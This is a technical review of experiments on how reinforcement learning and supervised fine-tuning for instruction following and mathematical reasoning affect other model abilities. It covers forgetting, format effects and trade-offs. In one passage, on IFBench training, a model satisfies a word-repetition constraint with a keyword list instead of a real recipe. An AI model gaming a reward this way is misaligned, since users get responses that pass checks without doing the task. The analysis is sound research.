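Across four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models and three multiple-choice benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro, the average gain was 22.5 points when scored with the usual programs and 4.0 when scored with Lyu's, so 82% of the 22.5 points came from answer format. When language models read a sample of the responses instead, the share was 77%. The share depends heavily on the models, and for a 32-billion-parameter model trained with a different recipe it was only 2%, because the starting model already boxed its answers when asked.

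These percentages do not carry over directly to VerIF because Lyu's starting models had received no post-training and their RL rewarded correct mathematics. Lyu included BBH, but the estimated share there varied by 50 points or more depending on which comparisons were counted. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) reports that a base model's answers on Reasoning Gym, a set of generated puzzles, often did not match the form the checker expected. A version trained by RL on the same kinds of puzzle generally used the expected form.

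Format is a less obvious explanation for the rise in GSM8K scores. In Lyu's experiments, 96% to 97% of the readable answers to GSM8K and MATH-500 were in a box before and after RL, and programs that read the box measured almost no gain from format. But format can also have a large effect on maths scores. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports that GRPO on GSM8K raised MATH-500 accuracy by 13 points under strict scoring but only 3 under lenient scoring.

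Some gains from training without a correctness reward go beyond better formatting. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) rewarded models for being confident in their own responses, without using the right answers. These models generally did better than models rewarded only for using the correct format. Regrading Peng and colleagues' GSM8K responses with a more lenient program would show whether VerIF's gains also go beyond formatting.

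### Better reading, or unfinished training

The gains may also come from closer reading, a possibility already considered for Hindsight Instruction Replay. Both models improved on DROP, which depends heavily on careful reading. But DROP expects short answers, so the way a model presents its answers can also affect its score. Closer reading should also help with the olympiad problems in Omni-MATH, yet scores there show no clear change.

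There is better evidence that Tulu 3 SFT simply had easy gains left to make. The Allen Institute followed SFT with preference tuning (DPO) and then RL to produce the finished Tulu 3. In Peng and colleagues' tests, the finished model scores 88.4% on GSM8K, compared with 78.8% after SFT alone. VerIF training raised the SFT model's score to 83.4%, closing about half of that gap. Pyatkin and colleagues measured 76.2% after SFT, 84.3% after DPO and 87.6% after the final RL. The score therefore rose 8.1 points during preference tuning on general responses, compared with 4.6 points during VerIF training.

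Pyatkin and colleagues also trained the DPO version of Tulu on constraints. Its GSM8K score fell from 84.3% to 83.2%, a change of about one standard error on the full benchmark. Training on constraints thus came with a gain after SFT but not after DPO. The three models in the Hindsight Instruction Replay experiment had also completed their developers' post-training, and their MATH-500 scores barely changed. One would expect this pattern if VerIF supplied part of a general improvement that a later stage would otherwise have brought. However, the comparison can't isolate the effect of the starting model, because the training data and rewards also differed.

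### Memorisation as the authors' explanation

Peng and colleagues explain the results by contrasting RL with SFT. They say that SFT leads a model to memorise patterns in its training examples and is prone to causing catastrophic forgetting, while RL mostly strengthens the best patterns the model has already learned and so puts less existing knowledge at risk.

This could explain why scores did not fall, but not why GSM8K scores rose. Peng and colleagues found unused ability in instruction following. On IFEval, the chance that at least one of 64 responses succeeded was more than 20 points higher than the chance that a single response did. RL can make those successes more frequent because the checks identify them, but VerIF has no comparable check for a correct mathematical solution. Raising the probability of tokens the model already ranked first would not be enough either, because at temperature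 0 it always writes the top-ranked token. Training must have changed which token ranked first at some point in the solutions.

Like Hindsight Instruction Replay, VerIF reports no out-of-domain scores for an SFT version, so the contrast between RL and SFT remains untested. The stability may also be due to the amount of training, since a few thousand prompts, with small updates and a KL penalty, might have left other abilities intact under either method.

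### Meeting the constraint and neglecting the task

In their IFBench study, published in July 2025, Pyatkin and colleagues used code alone to compute the reward. They took prompts from the Tulu training data and attached constraints from IFEval and from 29 new types that they wrote for training, none of which appears in IFBench. The DPO version of Tulu rose from 81.1% to 92.2% on IFEval and from 25.5% to 44.6% on IFBench. Much of the skill therefore carried over to constraints the model had not seen. The largest gain, from 7.0% to 48.1%, came on constraints about individual words, such as using only words whose length is a prime number.

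The responses became worse in other ways. Pyatkin and colleagues removed the constraints from the test prompts and asked GPT-4.1 to rate how well each response answered what remained. It rated the starting model's responses higher than the trained model's on both IFEval and IFBench prompts. The trained model's AlpacaEval score also fell, from 33.5% to 21.3%.

One of their examples, a prompt for a tiramisu recipe in which no word appears twice, shows how the reward produces this result. Suppose the model samples four responses. Three are usable recipes that repeat "the" or "cream", and each scores 0. The fourth is a list of a dozen different words, several of them ingredients, and it scores 1. GRPO therefore makes the list more likely and the recipes less likely. A recipe that avoided repetition would also have scored 1, the same as the list. The code gives no extra reward for writing a proper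 recipe, which makes the constraint harder to meet.

Ordinary benchmarks may reveal little of this neglect, because their questions contain few constraints for the model to prioritise. The trained Tulu model's BBH score changed by only 0.2 points, and its small loss on GSM8K could be noise. But its MMLU score fell from 68.7% to 66.4%, a drop of about six standard errors on the full benchmark, although Pyatkin and colleagues describe the two scores as comparable.

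Pyatkin and colleagues also trained the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, with no KL penalty and a prompt template that told it to reason before answering. It scored 53.7% on IFBench, well above Tulu, but only 15.3% on GSM8K, 26.0% on BBH and 1.1% on AlpacaEval. They attribute the low scores to the lack of earlier post-training. They give no scores from before the training, so the size of any loss is unknown. Unreadable answers could explain part of the GSM8K and BBH results, as with R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, but are less likely to explain the AlpacaEval result, because a judge model reads the whole response.

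VerIF's soft constraints might guard against such neglect, because many describe the content of a real response and a string of keywords would fail them. In the published version of their paper, Peng and colleagues report that VerIF raised Tulu 3 SFT's score from 32% to 42% on CFBench, which tests a broad range of constraints. With the code checks alone, the score stayed at 32%. VerIF also raised the same model's AlpacaEval score from 7.9% to 22.0%, whereas Pyatkin and colleagues' training lowered the score of the DPO version. The different starting models could explain much of that contrast too, since DPO alone had raised Tulu's AlpacaEval score from 12.4% to 33.5% in Pyatkin and colleagues' tests.

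To restore response quality, Pyatkin and colleagues propose adding a preference model to the reward. This brought AlpacaEval back up to 31.6%, recovering most of the lost quality. IFEval was 86.1%, still five points above the starting model, but IFBench was only 30%, a loss of about three quarters of the gain on unseen constraints. A shorter training run may account for some of that loss.

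## Whether instruction following and reasoning trade off

Pyatkin and colleagues' preference model improved the quality of responses but made instruction following worse. In *Instructions are all you need*, Ren, He and colleagues (2025) describe a similar trade-off between instruction following and reasoning. They used RL to train eight models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters to follow instructions, and scores fell on some general benchmarks. They explain that the two abilities are distinct and that "fine-tuning to enhance one often comes at the expense of the other".

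Practising one of two distinct abilities may fail to improve the other, but it harms the other only if the two compete for something, such as the same parameters or the same space in a response. The size of the loss is unclear because the paper shows the general scores in a chart, and its text doesn't specify which benchmarks fell or how far they fell. The same paragraph concludes that the method can maintain a model's general abilities.

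### Mathematics inside the instruction training

Ren and colleagues collected 3,000 prompts and had GPT-4o add constraints to them. They then turned each prompt into a series, with one constraint in the first version, two in the second and so on up to five, so that a weak model would earn some reward early on. This produced 13,570 instructions. Code checks the hard constraints, and a small classifier estimates the probability that a response meets each soft one.

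The classifier needs no human labels. For example, if the third constraint in a series requires a courteous tone, the response to the three-constraint prompt serves as an example of courtesy, and the response to the two-constraint prompt serves as an example without it. The reward is the average over all constraints.

The training set also contains 4,501 mathematics problems and 1,929 science questions, which together make up 32% of its 20,000 items. A correct answer to these questions earns a reward of 1 and a wrong answer earns 0. Ren and colleagues included them to maintain general abilities, much as OpenAI mixed pre-training text into the training of its 2022 model InstructGPT.

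The mixture of instructions and problems makes the general scores hard to interpret. If the instructions alone lowered a model's mathematics score by three points and the added problems raised it by three, the score would not change. Stable scores therefore cannot show that instruction RL alone preserves reasoning. A drop is ambiguous too, because training on one kind of science question could lower scores on another. Separating the effects would require a second run on the 13,570 instructions without the 6,430 problems. Ren and colleagues tried removing the code checks and the gradual build-up of constraints, but they report no run without the problems.

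Hindsight Instruction Replay and VerIF are better evidence on this point because neither rewarded correct answers to math problems. The mixture more closely resembles a proposal by Peng and colleagues, who concluded from VerIF's results that developers could add instruction training to their existing RL pipelines.

### Small gains, and small losses on competition mathematics

*Beyond the Trade-off* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by the same team, used the same 6,430 problems and gives exact scores for two 7-billion-parameter models. The team trained R1-Distill-Qwen-7B directly with RL. Before RL, they trained Qwen2.5-7B with SFT on responses to 1,361 constrained instructions. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote these responses, which included its reasoning.

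FOLIO tests logical deduction, and BBEH is a harder successor to BBH. AIME is an American mathematics competition for high-school students, with 30 problems a year.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-7B: start → SFT → RL | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B: start → RL |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 49.9 → 51.4 → 52.7 | 56.1 → 56.2 |
| FOLIO | 57.6 → 64.5 → 62.1 | 69.5 → 71.9 |
| GPQA Diamond | 34.9 → 33.8 → 34.9 | 49.1 → 50.0 |
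| BBEH | 44.5 → 45.0 → 48.5 | 47.5 → 48.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 7.2 → 8.9 → 8.2 | 51.2 → 49.9 |
| AIME 2025 | 2.6 → 6.0 → 5.2 | 38.7 → 36.0 |

On IFEval, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 73.9% to 83.9% and R1-Distill-Qwen-7B from 61.7% to 71.7%. Ren and colleagues single out FOLIO and MMLU-Pro as benchmarks that their method can improve. For Qwen2.5-7B, the whole gain on FOLIO came from SFT, and RL then reversed about a third of it. All five FOLIO scores match a whole number of correct answers out of 203, which suggests that the test had only 203 questions. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's gain of 2.4 points would then amount to five more correct answers, which is less than one standard error.

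The MMLU-Pro results are more reliable. RL left R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's score unchanged and raised Qwen2.5-7B's by 1.3 points, almost three standard errors on the full benchmark. The science questions in the training set could explain that gain.

AIME is the only benchmark in the table on which RL lowered both models' scores, and it did so for both years, even though more than a fifth of the training items were mathematics problems. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's falls of 1.3 and 2.7 points may be due to chance. Although each score averages 30 answers per problem, random variation in the model's answers alone still gives the difference between two scores a standard error of up to 2.4 points.

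If the drops are real, shorter responses may be one cause. Training cut responses off at 8,192 tokens, while the tests allowed 32,000. A solution that ran past the training limit would usually have received no reward, even if it would have reached the right answer. In the October paper, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's responses to mathematics problems became shorter after an early peak. Ren and colleagues regard this as greater efficiency, but a model trained to stop sooner may also stop too early on problems that need long solutions.

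Most scores in *Beyond the Trade-off* held even though the training used no KL penalty. The mathematics and science problems might explain this, as might the limited training, about one and a quarter passes through the data.

### Reasoning models that ignore instructions

If the two abilities compete, training a model to reason should make it worse at following instructions. *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Gu et al., 2025) tests this with a new benchmark, MathIF, which has 420 mathematics problems ranging from grade-school arithmetic to AIME. Each problem comes with one to three constraints that code can check, such as avoiding commas, answering in Chinese or ending with a fixed phrase. "Hard accuracy" is the share of responses that meet every constraint, whether or not the answer is right.

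None of the 23 reasoning models followed instructions well. The best, Qwen3-14B, reached 50.7%. Among the small models, Qwen3-4B scored about 44%, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B 26% and Qwen2.5-Math-7B 9%. Most models also solved fewer problems when given constraints. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's correctness fell from 65.2% to 48.6%, and Qwen3-8B's from 69.5% to 66.4%.

Fu and colleagues interpret these drops as a trade-off, but constraints may just make a problem harder to answer. Constraints can also interfere with grading, because the final answer has to match the reference exactly. A correct answer could be marked wrong if the instructions ban capital letters or certain punctuation.

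Fu and colleagues also point out that responses that are both correct and obedient are rarer than those that are only correct or only obedient, and infer that models often sacrifice one aim for the other. But the same pattern would appear even if correctness and obedience were unrelated. R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B solved 31.7% of the constrained problems and met every constraint in 17.1% of responses. If these rates were independent, 5.4% of responses would be both correct and obedient, 26.2% would be only correct and 11.7% would be only obedient.

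Across all 23 models, however, those that solved more of the unconstrained problems also tended to obey more constraints, with a correlation of 0.77. Larger and better-trained models tend to be better at both, so the correlation does not rule out a trade-off within a single model. It does count against the paper's summary that models which reason more effectively often struggle to comply.

### What reasoning training does to one model

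Fu and colleagues also trained four Qwen base models on mathematics and tested how well they followed instructions before and after. SFT used 18,000 worked solutions from QwQ-32B, and RL rewarded correct final answers. Only Qwen2.5-7B clearly got worse at following instructions. The other three started at 10% hard accuracy or below, and no method lowered their accuracy by more than 2.1 points, about one and a half standard errors. The results for Qwen2.5-7B follow.

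| Training | Hard accuracy on MathIF (%) | Average mathematics accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.0 | 13.6 |
| SFT | 7.9 | 23.1 |
| SFT, then RL | 7.6 | 32.8 |
| RL | 10.5 | 28.4 |
| RL with a format bonus | 14.5 | 24.8 |

The format bonus adds 0.1 to the reward when the model uses the markers that separate its reasoning from its answer. With this bonus, RL lowered instruction following by only 1.4 points, which is within the noise, instead of 5.5. Mathematics still improved by 11.2 points, 3.6 less than with plain RL. A small change to the reward therefore changed the trade-off considerably, at least in this one model.

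Responses with longer working also met fewer constraints, but this comparison is confounded by difficulty, because harder problems need longer working and the models met fewer constraints on them. Fu and colleagues therefore changed the length directly by adding the word "Wait" each time R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B was about to finish its reasoning, which made it continue. As the number of additions rose from two to eight, the share of constraints met on grade-school problems fell steadily.

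They then gave the same model further RL on mathematics with different limits on response length. Responses that ran over the limit earned nothing.

| Length limit in training (tokens) | Hard accuracy on MathIF (%) | Average mathematics accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 17.1 | 36.1 |
| About 1,000 | 19.0 | 28.7 |
| About 2,000 | 16.4 | 36.3 |
| About 4,000 | 16.9 | 40.0 |
| About 8,000 | 14.3 | 39.8 |

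The results at the extremes fit a trade-off, since the lowest token limit gave the best instruction following and the worst mathematics scores. But at 4,000 tokens, mathematics improved by 3.9 points while instruction following barely changed. Doubling the limit didn't improve mathematics further and may have reduced instruction following somewhat, though each hard accuracy score has a standard error of about 1.8 points.

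Fu and colleagues suggest that long reasoning puts too much text between the instruction and the final answer. They tested this by repeating the constraint at the end of the reasoning. Hard accuracy rose from 17.1% to 21.7% for R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and from 43.8% to 59.3% for the much larger Qwen3-32B, while correctness fell by 9.3 and 6.2 points, respectively. The gain in hard accuracy supports their explanation. It also shows that some failures to follow constraints were not due to forgetting, because the same model, with the same parameters, followed constraints more often after a reminder.

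### The same mathematics taught in two ways

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) compare training methods more closely in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, although their model, Qwen3-14B-Base, is larger than the small models considered here. They trained three versions of it on about 47,000 mathematics problems. The first imitated solutions that Qwen3-32B wrote with its thinking mode on, and the second imitated solutions written with thinking off. The third learned by GRPO, with a reward for correct answers.

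All three versions improved on MATH-500 from a starting score of 60.4%. The SFT versions reached 85.0% with thinking and 77.2% without, and the RL version reached 87.8%. On IFEval, which measures instruction following, both SFT versions lost more than 26 points, while the RL version gained 0.8, well within the noise.

One example suggests how SFT harms instruction following. The prompt asked for a resignation email with a title in double angular brackets. Huan and colleagues checked how the starting model ranked each token in the RL and SFT models' responses. Only 14 tokens in the RL model's response had shifted in rank, compared with 158 in the SFT model's. Many of the 158 were words such as "Wait", "Hmm" and "Alternatively", which the teacher model uses when working through mathematics. If such words reach the final text, the response can exceed a word limit or lack a required opening.

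Some of the other losses after SFT probably reflect this change of style more than lost ability. HaluEval tests whether a model can recognise false statements, usually with yes-or-no questions. The SFT model trained on thinking scored 2.3% on it, while guessing would give about 50%, so the scoring program probably could not parse most of the model's answers. On IFEval, however, an intrusive style is a real failure because the benchmark tests the form of the response.

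Huan and colleagues also conclude that RL on mathematics improves tasks that need little reasoning. Their index divides the average relative gain on four such tasks by the average relative gain in mathematics, and is 29% for the RL version. Nearly nine-tenths of the gain on those four tasks comes from CoQA, a test of conversational question answering, where the score rose from 10.0% to 28.2%. The index is therefore weak evidence that mathematics training improves instruction following, though the unchanged IFEval score is better evidence that the training need not harm it.

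Results from other models fit this pattern. In *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Tang, Hua and colleagues (2026) tested eight public models, with 7 or 32 billion parameters, that other developers had trained by SFT on mathematical reasoning. These models scored an average of 18.6 points lower on IFEval than the models they were trained from. *The Reasoning Trap* (2025) reports a much smaller change after RL that taught Qwen2.5-7B to reason and use software tools.

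| Source | Starting model | Reasoning training | IFEval: before → after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huan and colleagues | Qwen3-14B-Base | SFT, thinking on | 69.2 → 42.3 |
| Huan and colleagues | Qwen3-14B-Base | SFT, thinking off | 69.2 → 41.4 |
| Tang and colleagues | Average over eight pairs | SFT | 71.3 → 52.7 |
| Huan and colleagues | Qwen3-14B-Base | RL | 69.2 → 70.0 |
| *The Reasoning Trap* | Qwen2.5-7B | RL | 62.4 → 59.8 |

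The 2.6-point fall in the last row is a little over one standard error. That model's score on ComplexBench, a test with several constraints per prompt, also fell by 1.4 points, while its score on a test of tool use rose by 9.9. But the model became much more prone to "tool hallucination", such as calling a tool that does not exist, and this did not show up in any of the three benchmark scores. A stable IFEval score therefore does not guarantee that a model is still reliable in other ways.

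### A conflict in the task or in the training

If instruction following and reasoning truly conflicted, a response could satisfy the constraints only if its reasoning were worse. Tang and colleagues designed their method to reduce forgetting, but it is also a useful test of this. They gave each problem to a model trained by SFT, then passed its response to the original model, which wrote the final answer. They did no further training.

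| System | Correct on MathIF (%) | Hard accuracy on MathIF (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 40.6 | 50.1 |
| Model after SFT on mathematics | 65.0 | 21.3 |
| Both in sequence | 64.0 | 45.8 |

Together, the two models solved almost as many problems as the SFT model alone and followed instructions almost as often as the original alone, so the constraints and the mathematics were compatible in most cases. In one case, the SFT model found the remainder of a polynomial but wrote a capital R where the prompt required lower case, and the original model kept the answer and corrected the letter. Because this arrangement needs two models, it does not prove that a single small model can have both skills. Still, it makes it unlikely that a conflict inherent in the task explains a fall of 29 points in hard accuracy.

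The training method explains more. SFT on a teacher's solutions lowered IFEval scores by 19 to 28 points, while RL lowered them by less than three. RL reduced instruction following more clearly in Fu and colleagues' experiment with the Qwen2.5-7B base model, but most of that loss disappeared when the reward included a small bonus for format. Neither form of mathematics training trained the models to follow unrelated instructions, but RL appears to have disrupted this behavior less.

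This evidence concerns the loss of instruction following from reasoning training. Instruction training may not reduce reasoning by the same amount, and Ren and colleagues' claim of a general trade-off goes beyond their results on that effect. The exact scores in their earlier paper show that two models gained about ten points on IFEval with no clear loss in reasoning, though the added problems helped.

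Instruction following and reasoning could still plausibly conflict over response length, because instruction training can favour shorter responses and difficult mathematics needs long ones. When Fu and colleagues trained R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with their tightest length limit, its mathematics score fell by 7.4 points, even though every training problem was mathematical. Training on mathematics does not prevent such a loss if the model also learns to stop too early. Repeating Ren and colleagues' training with a limit of 32,000 tokens, to match their tests, would show whether the small losses on AIME have the same cause.

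## Supervised and reinforcement learning compared on the same instructions

When models learned mathematics, SFT damaged their instruction following far more than RL did. The Hindsight Instruction Replay and VerIF experiments did not establish whether SFT also damages mathematical ability more than RL when models learn to follow instructions. Chen and colleagues tested this directly by training four small models on the same instruction prompts with either SFT or RL and measuring the effect on abilities that the prompts did not target.

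### One set of prompts, three kinds of training

The four models were Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B, all already post-trained by their developers. The prompts contain IFEval-style constraints and come from the Tulu 3 training data. Chen and colleagues used 13,000 of them for training and 1,972 for testing. A test set of that size gives a standard error of about 1.1 percentage points at 50% accuracy.

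Each model learned from these prompts in three separate ways. In SFT, it imitated answers written by Llama-3.3-70B, a much larger model. In "Self-SFT", it wrote five answers to each prompt before training, then trained on the ones that passed the checks. In RL, it wrote five new answers to each prompt during training, and GRPO gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for any other, with a KL coefficient of 0.05. Each method made two passes through the data.

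One prompt, for example, asks for a courteous critique in two paragraphs. Under SFT, the model imitates the 70-billion-parameter model's critique on both passes through the data. Under Self-SFT, it imitates critiques it wrote before training, although by the second pass it may no longer write that way. Under GRPO, it writes five new critiques on each pass. A check removed wrong answers from both SFT datasets, so any forgetting under SFT came from imitating correct answers.

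### Similar gains and very different losses

Both models learned the instructions slightly better with SFT than with GRPO. On the held-out prompts, Llama-3.1-8B gained 25.2 points with SFT and 18.4 with GRPO, and Qwen2.5-7B gained 24.2 and 17.0. But SFT lowered Llama's average score on other tasks by 27.8 points, compared with 3.4 for GRPO. Qwen's average fell by 5.6 points with SFT and 0.2 with GRPO. The choice of model mattered almost as much as the method, since SFT lowered Llama's average five times as much as Qwen's for nearly the same gain on the instructions.

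For both smaller models, training on the model's own answers (Self-SFT) instead of another model's removed more than half of the difference in average score between SFT and GRPO. Llama-3.2-1B's average fell by 26.2 points after SFT, 6.9 after Self-SFT and 1.6 after GRPO. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the drops were 6.2, 3.0 and 0.6. When the training task was MMLU, however, Llama-3.2-1B lost more points after Self-SFT (34.6) than after SFT (28.9).

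These figures do not show how forgetting depends on model size, because the two smaller models used a learning rate twenty times that of the two larger ones (0.0001 versus 0.000005, according to the paper's appendix). Any difference in forgetting between the two pairs could come from the learning rate.

The drop also doesn't measure reasoning alone, because it is an average over five tests: MATH, MMLU, an arithmetic game called Countdown, and two safety tests, WildJailbreak and WildGuardTest. In Countdown, the model must combine given numbers into an equation that reaches a target. The safety tests measure how a model responds to harmful requests and to attempts to get around its refusals. Llama's average drop of 3.4 points after GRPO is a total of 17 points across the five tests. It could have lost 3.4 points on each, or 17 on one safety test and none in mathematics. The 27.8-point drop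 after SFT is a total of 139 points, more than any single test could lose, so scores must have fallen on at least two tests.

Chen and colleagues also tested the larger models on AlpacaEval. Llama scored 41.6% before this training, 23.5% after SFT on instructions and 43.1% after GRPO. Qwen scored 36.5%, 22.5% and 35.2%, respectively. RL on constraints therefore does not always make ordinary responses worse, although Pyatkin and colleagues' constraint training had cut a Tulu model's AlpacaEval score by about 12 points.

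### Taking GRPO apart

Unlike SFT, GRPO has a KL penalty, weights each answer by an advantage, and trains on answers from the current model. Chen and colleagues changed these features one at a time.

Removing the KL penalty left the balance of gain and drop about the same for every model and task, except for the Llama models trained on instructions. The penalty therefore cannot be the general reason that RL causes little forgetting. The exception matters here because this report is about instruction training, and the penalty may prevent some of the forgetting in Llama models.

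To test the effect of the advantage, they replaced GRPO with REINFORCE, an older algorithm that multiplies each answer's update by its reward alone. If one of five answers is correct, GRPO gives it an advantage of +2 and each of the others −0.5. If four are correct, each gets +0.5 and the wrong one gets −2. REINFORCE gives every correct answer a weight of 1 and every wrong one 0, however rare success is. With these rewards, it amounts to SFT on the model's own correct answers, sampled again at every step. The table shows gains and drops in points; a negative drop is an improvement.

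| Model | Training task | SFT: gain / drop | REINFORCE: gain / drop | GRPO: gain / drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Instructions | 25.2 / 27.8 | 17.8 / 7.7 | 18.4 / 3.4 |
| | MMLU | 11.1 / 38.5 | 8.6 / −0.1 | 14.6 / −0.2 |
| | Countdown | 25.5 / 36.4 | 7.5 / −0.8 | 60.4 / −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Instructions | 24.2 / 5.6 | 5.7 / 2.9 | 17.0 / 0.2 |
| | MMLU | 9.4 / 14.6 | 6.4 / −0.6 | 8.4 / 0.2 |
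| | Countdown | 10.4 / 29.2 | 11.9 / −0.1 | 29.2 / −0.3 |

The MMLU results are the clearest evidence that a model can retain its abilities without GRPO's advantage estimate. REINFORCE produced gains not far below SFT's with no drop, while SFT caused drops of 38.5 and 14.6 points. On Countdown, Llama learned so little from REINFORCE that its stability is weaker evidence. Models trained on instructions with REINFORCE did forget. Llama dropped 7.7 points, more than twice its drop under GRPO, for almost the same gain. Qwen lost about half a point for every point it gained, compared with a quarter of a point under SFT. Chen and colleagues conclude that the advantage estimate mainly affects how much a model learns, which fits the MMLU and Countdown results better than the instruction results.

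The remaining difference is the source of the data. To test this, Chen and colleagues kept the SFT loss and changed only the answers. In their "Iterative-SFT", the model writes new answers at the start of each epoch (one pass through the data) and trains on the correct ones. On both Qwen models, it learned the instructions and MMLU at least as well as SFT, with little or no more forgetting than GRPO. The first epoch is the same as in Self-SFT, since the starting model writes the answers in both, so the benefit must come from replacing those answers once the model has changed. Neither a reward signal in the loss nor fresh samples at every step seems necessary.

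In another test, ordinary SFT on answers that a model had produced during a GRPO run also caused only slightly more forgetting than GRPO. The model being trained did not generate these answers during SFT, so training data can be somewhat off-policy without causing much forgetting.

Chen and colleagues conclude that on-policy data is the main reason RL forgets less. The evidence for this is narrower for instructions than for MMLU. They tested Iterative-SFT only on Qwen models, which forgot much less than Llama under every method. The ablations of the penalty and the advantage both gave their weakest results on Llama trained on instructions.

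Fresh data also explains only part of what GRPO does. *Is It RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) compared GRPO with fine-tuning on a model's own correct answers, using Qwen3-4B-Base and a set of counting problems. GRPO led by 10.9 points on held-out problems. Sampling new answers in each of three rounds of fine-tuning recovered only 3.2 of those points, but GRPO had refreshed its samples 300 times. The experiment measured learning, not forgetting, and supports the view that the two have partly different causes.

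### A rival explanation from the advantage

Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, reached a different conclusion from similar results. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which handles images as well as text, on seven question-answering tasks in sequence. After the last task, accuracy was on average 10.4 points below each task's best score with SFT and 2.3 points below with GRPO. When they trained the text-only Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K and then on medical licensing questions, the drops were 10.4 points with SFT and 1.8 with GRPO.

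Their original paper, published in July 2025, credited implicit regularisation by the advantage estimate, which was supposed to restrain harmful updates. A later revision gives a simpler explanation. If every answer to a prompt earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the model does not change. GRPO therefore skips prompts that the model always gets right or always gets wrong. SFT pushes the model towards the reference answer every time, even when the prompt is far beyond the model's ability.

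Skipping prompts the model has already mastered is not essential to preventing forgetting. When all five answers to a prompt are correct, GRPO makes no update and REINFORCE makes five, yet REINFORCE caused no forgetting after training on MMLU. When all five are wrong, neither algorithm makes an update, so REINFORCE cannot show whether skipping impossible prompts helps. Self-SFT also excludes prompts with no correct answer, but Llama-3.2-1B still lost 34.6 points after Self-SFT training on MMLU, so skipping those prompts is not enough to prevent forgetting.

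Lai and colleagues' own results also cast doubt on the idea that prompts for which the model earns no reward cause forgetting. They removed every prompt for which none of the model's sampled answers earned a reward, expecting training to be cleaner and take less compute. Forgetting should then have fallen, but it rose from 2.3 to 4.5 points. Their main evidence for the idea is a set of curves in which training on hard prompts eventually went wrong, but those curves show accuracy on the training task, not on older tasks.

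One of their results does suggest that the advantage matters. ReMax, another RL algorithm, also trains on the model's current answers, but it compares each one with the answer the model would give by always choosing its most probable token. After the seven tasks, ReMax had lowered the MMLU-Pro score by 12.1 points, while GRPO had raised it by 0.8. Both used on-policy data, so the data alone cannot explain the difference. However, ReMax lowered the score only when the prompt asked the model to reason before answering. Without that request, the score rose by a point, which suggests that training had disturbed the model's written reasoning more than its knowledge.

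The KL penalty also matters in this setting. Without it, GRPO learned the seven tasks about as well but became unstable, and the researchers had to restart training several times. The resulting model scored 74.2% with reasoning on POPE, which tests whether a model describes objects that are not in an image, compared with 88.5% for GRPO with the penalty.

### A toy model with two modes

It is not obvious why on-policy data should protect old abilities, because the training objectives suggest that RL would cause more forgetting than SFT. The forward divergence behind SFT heavily penalises a model for giving low probability to anything in the data. The reverse divergence behind RL allows the model to concentrate on one good kind of answer and neglect others.

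Chen and colleagues explored the puzzle with bell curves on a number line. The ideal policy has two peaks, or modes. The "old" mode, centred on −3, represents existing knowledge and holds 75% of the probability. The "new" mode, centred on 3.5, represents the task to be learned and holds the other 25%. The policy being trained learns when it overlaps more with the new mode and forgets when it overlaps less with the old one. SFT draws its samples from the new mode, while RL draws them from the policy being trained.

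They first gave the policy a single bell curve, placed near the old mode. A single curve cannot cover two distant modes well, so it has to move away from the old one to learn the new one. By the time the overlap with the new mode had risen by 0.9, the overlap with the old mode had fallen by 0.64 under SFT and 0.70 under RL. SFT forgot slightly less because the forward divergence stretches the curve across both modes, as the usual intuition predicts.

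The result reverses when the policy starts with two bell curves, a larger one near the old mode and a smaller one at 0.5, between the old and new modes. RL moves the smaller curve towards 3.5 and leaves the larger one nearly unchanged. SFT also moves the smaller curve, but it takes probability away from the old mode to cover the new samples sooner. With SFT, overlap with the old mode falls by 0.12 at a high learning rate, while at a low rate the old mode survives but the policy fails to learn the new one. Chen and colleagues argue that a language model resembles the two-curve policy because it already has many ways of responding, some of them close to what the new task needs.

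Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, proved results about this model that show where the difference comes from. Suppose that both curves already have the right shape and do not overlap, and the only thing left to learn is the share $w$ of probability on the old mode. The two losses are then

$$L_{\text{SFT}} = \ln\frac{1}{1-w} \qquad\qquad L_{\text{RL}} = w\ln\frac{w}{0.75} + (1-w)\ln\frac{1-w}{0.25}$$

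| Share on the old mode | SFT loss | RL loss |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1.39 | 0.00 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.14 |
| 25% | 0.29 | 0.55 |
| 0% | 0.00 | 1.39 |

SFT does best by abandoning the old mode, because the new data never contain it, while RL does best by leaving the share at 75%. But the formulas give RL a large advantage from the start, because its target already includes the old mode. In real training, the KL penalty puts old behaviour into the target by making the ideal policy a reweighted version of the starting model. GRPO without the penalty has no such target, yet it still caused little forgetting in most of Chen and colleagues' tests, so the proof does not explain that result.

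The toy model also puts old and new behaviour in a single probability distribution, so making one more likely makes the other less likely. A language model has a separate distribution for every prompt, so raising the probability of an answer to a request for a critique doesn't directly lower the probability of the answer to an algebra problem. It can do harm only by changing parameters that the two share. Experiments with replay, which mixes some material from earlier tasks into the training data, show how much this difference matters. In the toy model, SFT with 1% old data leaves only 1% of the probability on the old mode. *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that replaying the model's own answers to earlier tasks, at a budget of 1%, reduced Qwen2.5-7B's average performance drop on those tasks from 13.9 points to 2.3. At a budget of 10%, the drop was 0.7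 points.

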